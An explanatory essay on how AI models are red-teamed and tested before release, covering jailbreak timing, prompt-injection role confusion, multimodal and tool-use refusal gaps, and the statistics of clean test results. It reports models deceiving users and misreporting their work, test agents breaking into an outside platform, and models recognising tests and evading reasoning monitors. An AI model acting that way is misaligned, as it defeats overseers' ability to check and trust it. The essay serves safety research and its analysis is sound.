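AISI has tested models before release since at least November 2024, when it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By December 2025, AISI had broken every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

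The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and only in AISI's tests for biological misuse. Davies explains that the team jailbroke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes were mostly spent trying an old method. Davies also describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The time also varied between companies, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

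Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate work by the companies, such as adding classifiers, and much less to models becoming more intelligent. A more intelligent model therefore doesn't automatically have better safeguards.

The cyber results from 2026 don't clearly continue the upward trend. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, and jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol often took "hours" as well. But AISI's methods had also improved. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so six hours of its work in 2026 may be a much stronger attack than seven hours was earlier. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks.

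### Assigned topics and the wording of instructions

Invited testers mostly look for what they have been asked to find. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists nine subjects for the manual tests done before the release of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss universities. They range from weapons and hacking to bad health advice and defamation of private individuals. The list is sensible, but testers following it would have had no reason to check for unrelated quirks, such as how often a model mentions goblins.

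How a company words its instructions to testers may also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions did little more than tell people to make the AI behave badly, while others included several hundred words of rules and categories. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

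The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions varied. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all. A separate model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

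Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. Including definitions of harm lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Attacks succeeded least often with medium-length instructions, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

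More detailed instructions sometimes made the attacker less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks based on a general instruction about physical harm worked 13.9% of the time. When the instruction named a specific weapon, the rate fell to 5.3%, probably because the attacker went straight to a subject the developer had trained the model to refuse. A company that directs its testers to its best-defended subject could get a reassuring result for the same reason.

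All the attackers were AI models, however, and an experienced human might ignore unhelpful instructions. The result for examples is also weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Whether a version had examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, so some other feature of those originals could have made the difference. The findings on detail are stronger because the researchers varied the level of detail themselves. Feffer and colleagues saw the same main patterns when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model. They recommend that anyone who publishes a success rate also publish the instructions, or at least describe them.

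### When test results stop a launch

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex and do harder work with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but that in tests it was also more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer instead.

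After the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI promised to hold back releases over problems such as deception. It did so in this case, at some commercial cost and shortly before its annual developer conference. It also had particular reason to be careful because its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months earlier.

GPT-6.1 Astra produced these failures without being jailbroken. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, and OpenAI still launched it. One likely reason is that a company can adjust a classifier within days in response to a jailbreak and watch for misuse afterward, while a model that gives users false accounts of its work probably needs more training. In both cases, OpenAI decided for itself what was good enough.

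### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests are based on the assumption that a model will behave the same way once the public has it. It may not if it can detect that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or files that are too tidy. AISI once ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment, with some countermeasures in place. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

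During training, developers reward good behaviour in situations they have set up, many of which look like tests. The model may learn to be careful in such situations but be less careful in ordinary work, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. When AISI checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed this awareness in 3.2% of cases, and in 9% when testers placed it in a task where sabotage had already begun. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests for deception, found it in 16% of its own samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reported that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 41.1% at high reasoning effort.

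Apollo pointed out that, despite the drop to 16%, the model might have been just as aware and written about it less. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in Mythos 5's internal activity as well as its text, and found that the model didn't always write about it.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

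A model can recognise that it is being tested and still misunderstand the test's purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that takes a jailbreak attempt for a safety test might refuse more firmly than it would with a real criminal, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. If it took the attempt for a harmless test of skill, it might help more readily, making the safeguards look weaker than they are.

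One partial remedy is to test with real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removed GPT-5.5's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then checked the new replies for violations of OpenAI's policies. From the results, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that unsafe replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. People wrote these messages for their own purposes, so the messages should contain fewer signs of a test. But those people were talking to GPT-5.5, so the conversations can't include requests that users would think of only after trying the new model.

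## Experiments on why a new model fails in new places

Developers base many pre-release tests on how earlier models failed. Those tests are most useful if a new model fails in the same places, and researchers have tested to what extent it does. Much of this work starts from two explanations of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Competing aims and uneven training

They called one explanation "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In one test, instructions about wording made an ordinary refusal awkward to write, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it complied with none, so the extra text alone did not cause the failures.

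The other explanation, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining includes a much wider range of text than refusal training, which uses far fewer examples, probably written mostly in plain language. A model can therefore learn to understand a kind of request without learning to refuse it. The researchers couldn't see the companies' training data, so this was a hypothesis, but a comparison of two OpenAI models supported it. When they encoded the harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them and gave relevant answers to only 3%. GPT-4 could often read them and answered 34%, so its new ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack. It was better defended against a well-known role-play prompt, which worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

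The same thing can happen whenever a model gains an ability. A model that learns to read a new format can act on harmful requests in that format, and it will refuse them only if the developer included such examples in training or its existing refusals happen to cover them. Disguises can also be combined, and Wei and colleagues' strongest single attacks were combinations. They argued that making models larger would not be enough to solve this, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

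Developers have since closed some of the gaps found in 2023. Fixed disguises, including encoding, almost never worked when Franco tried them on Claude Fable 5, though its classifiers may be partly responsible. But abilities and refusals still don't generalize equally. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that training on long written reasoning improved models in many subjects, even when the examples came from a toy arithmetic game, but also weakened their safety. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the 2023 explanation to combined attacks, hypothesizing that techniques that fail individually can succeed together.

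### Pictures

Many newer models can answer a question about a picture by marking a place on it. Other software can then act on the mark, for example by clicking a button or moving a robot. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same picture and question, but one asked for a written answer and the other for a point or box. All five models refused less often when asked to mark the picture, by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most careful, but even its refusal rate for directly harmful requests fell from 93.6% to 74.1%.

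To test whether the format had left no room for a refusal, the researchers told four of the models that they could return dummy coordinates instead, and the gap remained. One model's written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the requests that relied on stereotypes, yet its final answer marked somebody or something in more than 99% of cases.

The team then retrained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, to see what was missing. When the training examples included refusals only as written answers, the model's rate of written refusals rose from 78.0% to 86.5% for directly harmful requests, but its refusal rate for marking requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. The training also included ordinary marking tasks, which may have taught the model to mark whatever anyone asked for. When the training examples included refusals only for marking requests, the rates rose to 95.6% for directly harmful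 requests and 94.2% for marking requests.

This is stronger evidence for mismatched generalization than the 2023 comparison, because the researchers controlled the added training data. It also shows that a developer can close such a gap after finding it. However, the model trained only on marking refusals also refused 55.0% of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 15.3%. Training on both kinds of refusal reduced that figure to 24.7%.

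A picture can also affect refusals even when it has nothing to do with the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank image to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 configurations. The image made ten configurations clearly stricter and seven clearly looser. With the image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, while one version of the older LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful ones, down from 61.8%.

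*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which covers models that read text and images, also found that the effect of an image varied by model. A tester who had worked only with Qwen3-VL-2B might wrongly expect images to make LLaVA harder to jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without classifiers, so a commercial service might still block some of the answers.

### Tools and long tasks

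A model with tools can carry out a harmful request instead of only describing how to do it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, including one that changes a student's grade. They took the harmful requests that each model had refused in ordinary chat and gave it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

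The researchers also measured a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal, and found it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, usually because the model stopped calling tools at all. This suggests that the weaker pattern was not the whole cause.

Leading commercial models had a similar problem in early 2026. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised, they refused in words after making a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 jailbreak attempts made under those instructions. Some of these runs may be less serious than they sound, because the researchers judged refusal by the model's last message.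 A model might have fetched private records and then declined to pass them on, though refusing after a bank transfer would not reverse it.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. In tests with *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, none of the 16 unsafe runs failed in the first four turns, so a test that ended there would have missed all of them. It took until turn 11 for half of them to fail, though 16 runs are too few to show reliably how failures are spread across turns.

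Length alone can also change refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the amount and type of text in a model's context and the task's position in it. Some models refused more often after the researchers added padding. As with blank images, a tester can't assume that the next model's refusals will shift in the same direction.

### Judging who is speaking

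Tools also expose a model to prompt injection, because they bring in web pages and emails. The software labels each piece of text with its source, and the model should obey the user but treat a web page only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of a text partly by its style, which can outweigh the label. The paper calls this "role confusion".

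In one experiment, an attack written in the style of a more trusted source succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the text to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones.

The researchers also looked for role confusion in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple detector on identical passages with different labels, so it could learn only what the labels changed. When they gave one model text written in the style of a user, the label had little effect. The detector rated the text 99.7% likely to be a user's when it was labeled as user text, and 87.6% likely when it was labeled as coming from a tool.

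*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that models can be misled by the layout of text as well as its style, and that how much they rely on each differs from model to model. In a simplified training experiment, teaching a model to ignore misleading style made it more vulnerable to misleading layout. Training the much larger Qwen3.5-27B against misleading style also failed to protect it from attacks that used layout.

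In ordinary conversations, style, layout and labels almost always agree. A model can rely on any of them and still do well in training, so two models may look equally good until somebody tests them on text where these cues conflict.

### 150 models with nearly identical training

Two models may also learn different habits when their developer changes nothing on purpose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models from DataDecide, a research project that had already pretrained three models with 1 billion parameters on each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a choice of texts and of rules for filtering and mixing them. The three models for each recipe used different random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in training, here the model's starting values and the order of the data.

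Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same post-training, the later stages that include refusal training. They did this with two seeds per model, which changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections and took 20 answers to every prompt, about 9.6 million in all. An automated judge marked whether each answer was a refusal. Each model then had 3,212 scores, one per prompt, ranging from 0 if it always refused to 1 if it never did.

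The researchers calculated the correlation between these lists. A correlation of 1 means that two models' scores rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Chance variation in the 20 answers would keep the correlation slightly below 1 even for two identical models. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each list's reliability by comparing one half of the answers with the other, then divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the raw correlation were 0.76 and both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.80.

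| What the two models share | Correlation of their scores | How often one model's weakest prompts break the other, relative to the first | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 99.4% | 67% |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 27% |
| Different data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 | 91.9% | Not stated |

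Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weak points. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation between models by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between prompts that two models have in common, was about 97% for the same run, 66% for a new run on the same data, and 61% for a new run on different data.

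The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. It also held for one recipe when the researchers used smaller models or replaced the safety data in post-training. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand to check whether the automated judge had created the effect. The gap between the same run and a new run remained with their labels, though it was smaller, at 0.156 compared with 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers.

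The team also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The resulting models correlated with those from the original run, and with each other, at an average of 0.844. This was much closer to the average for models trained on that recipe from different seeds (0.814) than for models that shared a pretraining run (0.985). Even with the same seed, the chips don't do every calculation in the same order, and small rounding differences can grow over the 69,369 steps of training. A developer could therefore repeat its own recipe and still get a model with somewhat different weak points.

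### Which attacks carry over

A correlation of 0.811 is high, so old jailbreaks can still be useful against a new model, though the study's title could suggest otherwise. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run. The prompts worked only about 7% less often. If they had got past the first model in 90 of 100 answers, they would have got past the other in about 84. Testers find similar results after a launch, such as the old jailbreak that also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

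The ranking of attacks changed much more. Part of the prompt set combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable wrappers for a request. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Chance alone would give about 1%. Even the 67% partly reflects luck, because each template was scored on only 5 to 24 prompts.

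Templates with similar success rates can easily swap places, but some larger leads reversed too. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a new pretraining run on the same data, and in 2.2% of comparisons within the same run. A new run reversed 8.9% of leads larger than 20 points.

These results are compatible because the strongest templates tend to work on every model, while many pairings of a template with a request work better on some runs than on others. When Chang and colleagues removed the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request, the gap between the same-run correlation and the new-run correlation grew from 0.210 to 0.525. An old collection of attacks is therefore a good starting point for testing a new model, but a tester who tries only the attack that worked best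 before could easily miss the new model's weakest point.

The data recipe had more influence on how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the differences between models in their average rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. The estimate for data is rough, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. A developer that improves its data might reduce the number of successful jailbreaks without being able to predict which ones will remain.

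It is unclear how well these results apply to the models people use every day. None of the 150 models had more than 1 billion parameters, all learned to refuse from public safety data, and none had classifiers. If a company put the same classifier around several models, their weak points might become more alike. The automated judge also missed many refusals. By its count, the average model failed to refuse 52.8% of the time, but a check of its labels reduced this to 27.8%.

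### New pretraining runs and updates

A company can build a release on a new pretraining run or give an existing model more training. The 0.984 came from post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples. A real update may add examples, change what the developer rewards or come with a new system prompt, and such changes were behind ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts. Old jailbreak results should therefore carry over less well after most real updates than they did between those seeds, even when the pretrained model stays the same.

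A developer can also return to an existing pretraining run and change only its last part. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested this with six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. Each copy was trained on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% as much as the model had already been trained on. One copy got general web text, for example, and another got safety text that included harmful requests and criticism of unsafe answers. All six then got the same instruction and refusal training, and they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, ability and following instructions.

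Their refusal rates diverged in the next stage, when the researchers trained every copy on the same examples of better and worse answers. The rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 for the one trained on safety text. For the other four, it fell only slightly less than for the web-text copy, or no less. A tester who saw the models just before this stage would have had no reason to expect the difference.

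The loss of refusals also fits the idea of competing objectives, because this stage rewarded preferred answers rather than safety. Training the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers also reduced refusals, again much more in the web-text copy. But Lu and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. The protection also almost disappeared when the last batch was a tiny fraction of all the pretraining text, so a large commercial model might need far more safety text for the same benefit.

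Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even if the data stays the same. Outsiders often can't tell when this applies, because a version number doesn't show whether the company pretrained a new model or updated an old one.

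## What a clean test result proves and what many outside testers add

Suppose a developer red-teams a new model with several hundred harmful prompts and it refuses them all. That is good evidence that the model's failure rate on such prompts is below one in ten, but almost no evidence about failures that happen once in a million conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

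### The arithmetic of a clean result

Kaur imagines the tester facing one of two models. The riskier one gives a harmful answer to a proportion p_u of prompts (u for unsafe), and the safer one to a smaller proportion, p_s. In the examples, p_s is half of p_u, because that is the improvement safety reports claim most often.

The riskier model gets through one prompt without failing with probability 1 − p_u, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For the safer model, the probability is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, meaning a test with no failures:

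[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The tester multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is the safer one.

AdvBench is a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts. If the riskier model fails on each prompt with probability p_u = 0.001 and the safer one with probability p_s = 0.0005, the riskier model would pass all 520 about 59% of the time and the safer one about 77% of the time. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.77, so a tester who began by thinking the model was equally likely to be either one would lower the probability that it is the riskier one from 50% to about 44%, which gives little reason to launch.

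If the model fails exactly once, the riskier model's doubled chance of failing on any given prompt would make the ratio 2, but the 519 clean answers lower it to 1.54. The tester's 50% probability that the model is the riskier one would rise to about 61%. The table applies the same formulas to other failure rates, with 520 prompts and a safer model that always fails half as often as the riskier one.

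| Riskier model's failure rate | A clean result multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by | Prompts needed for a clean result to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 138 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 | 138,629 |

At a rate of 1 in 100, the riskier model would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so a clean result would be surprising. It would lower the tester's probability that the model is the riskier one from 50% to about 7%. Kaur correctly points out that a clean result is then stronger evidence than a single failure. The comparison is a little odd, though, because even the safer model would usually fail two or three times at this rate, so a single failure also favours the safer model. The row for 1 in 500 shows the effect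 more clearly, because a single failure there favours the riskier model, while a clean result favours the safer one and moves the odds further. With 520 prompts, a clean result is the stronger evidence only at rates above about 1 in 750.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, even that many would not halve the odds. The largest of the paper's eight test collections has 2,100 prompts.

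A developer can always report an upper limit on the failure rate, which sounds less reassuring than "no harmful outputs" but tells the reader much more. Zero failures in 520 prompts means, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on less than 0.57% of such prompts. A model at that limit would still give about 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

All of this concerns how often a model fails. Whether it can give a certain kind of harmful help at all is a separate question. One confirmed example is almost enough to show that it can, but a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that gives such help very rarely would usually pass the test too.

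### Rare failures in public use

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100,000 independent test prompts (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000), so the developer would most likely miss it. Once the model is public, 100 million conversations would contain about 100 cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day on average, and that people send language models billions of queries daily.

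A model can fail a hundred times in public use without anyone reporting it. The user has to notice that something went wrong, and someone who got help with a crime has good reason to keep quiet. Public use is therefore much better at exposing failures that annoy or alarm people than failures they wanted.

These figures also hold only if every prompt is an independent draw with the same chance of failure, which is rarely true of test prompts. Prompt writers often produce dozens of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

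A failure might also occur in one in ten conversations of some unusual kind and nowhere else, and still average one in a million overall. Bing's strange replies came mostly in chats of 15 or more questions, so 100,000 short test chats might have missed them, while one tester could have found them in an evening of long chats. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

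The same prompt can also give different results each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with so many tries, even a small error rate would inflate these totals. Still, a test that asks each question only once misses a great deal.

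### Why deliberate search is different

Jailbreakers adapt each attempt to the last refusal instead of sending random prompts. Kaur's formula covers this if the two failure rates are replaced with q_1, the chance that a search gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q_0, the same chance for an acceptably safe model. How much a clean result proves depends on the gap between q_1 and q_0.

Suppose an expert's search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold (0.1 divided by 0.9). With random prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

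If an attack succeeds on 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9 when it works on a new model and 0.1 divided by 0.1 when it fails. Both equal 1, so neither result changes the odds. Anthropic made roughly this argument about Claude Fable 5 when it said that Pliny had used a weakness found in nearly all language models. FAR.AI's attacks were more informative because hundreds of them broke Grok 4.5 reliably and none broke Fable 5.

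An attack that breaks every model shows that they all have the weakness. It can't help a customer choose between them or show that the newest is worse than the rest. But Kaur assumes that some of the models are acceptably safe. If one attack got every model to give real help with a weapon, the sensible conclusion might be that none of them is acceptably safe.

Deliberate searches are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's standard. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a fresh approach. AISI's days of work on Fable 5 would therefore count as roughly one trial.

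To estimate q_1, a developer has to run the same search on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often the search succeeds. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak mean that the model is hard to jailbreak or that the search was weak.

### Four premises for outside testing

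Supporters of public testing argue that it is larger in scale than staff testing, involves more varied people and languages, doesn't start from the developer's assumptions, and examines the product the public uses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list and adds speed, because outsiders can react quickly when a new problem appears.

Rare failures are more likely to turn up when people make more attempts, which supports the premise about scale, and organised competitions show how much a crowd can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and produced 8,648 successful attacks. AISI and leading AI companies sponsored it, so public testing can involve the developers.

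More people should also find more kinds of flaw. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bug bounties for ordinary software. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another because each brings different skills and ways of thinking. This is only a correlation, and software with many easy bugs may attract more people. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for language models.

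A stronger objection is that developers may not need many outside testers, since they can now estimate rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when it usually produced a refusal. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they predicted results for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Angell and colleagues instead altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the alteration mathematically, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

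Both methods work only for prompts like those in the test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, which gets closer to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For disallowed content whose frequency changed substantially in the GPT-5 series, it predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

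The largest miss involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but ChatGPT's users got 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce. But OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and recommends continued red-teaming for such failures. The premise about scale still holds, though it is weaker for common failures than it was a few years ago.

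One reason to use a variety of testers is that tests reflect the people who write them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of harmful prompts, and found that they tended to overlook who the user is, how the conversation develops and where it takes place. Most such collections are in English and come from institutions in richer countries. A developer could run a very large number of prompts and still not learn how its model behaves in a language none of its staff speak.

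*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to recruit testers more widely. One exercise, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. Another, run with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias in nine countries and languages. The exercises show that recruiting widely is practical, but Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the findings with what company staff would have found.

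Releasing a model to the public doesn't guarantee that a broad range of people will test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites evidence that people from the Global South are underrepresented among outside evaluators as well. The hobbyists who test a model in its launch week aren't representative either. Ordinary users are a better source of variety because they use the model in their own languages, without trying to represent anyone.

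The developer's assumptions matter because its staff decide what counts as harm before they write a prompt. Kennedy and colleagues list this among the common criticisms of in-house teams. Kaur also compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, prompts within the collections scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the collections don't represent ordinary use, but not how closely they resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

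Outside testers also make assumptions, as their repeated attempts to get Molotov cocktail instructions show. They are less independent than they look, because developers decide who gets access and on what terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Outside testing is still useful if its assumptions differ from the developer's, even if they are no better.

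Testing the deployed product matters because a model's failure rate depends on its settings. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of bad behaviour usually varied more while a model was in use than it changed when a new model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation during use, so a pre-release result can go out of date without a new release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. Users get these updates automatically and seldom know what changed.

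Outsiders can also use OpenAI's method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 published conversations from 2023 and 2024 with newer models. For three recent models, the estimated failure rates were on average within about a factor of three of the true rates. But the errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour involving tools and long tasks as for other behaviour, because the old conversations contain little of either.

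### Objections

Public testing wastes effort. Hundreds of people may try the same trick on launch day, and software bug bounties have long struggled with duplicate and poor reports. But repeated attempts are still useful if the testers work separately. When fifty people try to break a model and fail, the result is closer to fifty trials than anything one team can produce, unless they copied their prompts from the same Discord channel, which makes it more like one trial.

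Attention-seeking is a more serious problem because it affects what people test as well as how they report it. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers left older bounties for new ones, and that the rate of discoveries fell after launch roughly in inverse proportion to the elapsed time raised to the power 0.4. At that rate, a programme's sixteenth week would produce about a third as many bugs as its first. If model testing follows the same pattern, most testers will have moved on by the time a developer quietly changes a system prompt in month four, though ordinary users will still be using the model. Paying people to test older models and crediting them for careful records would both help.

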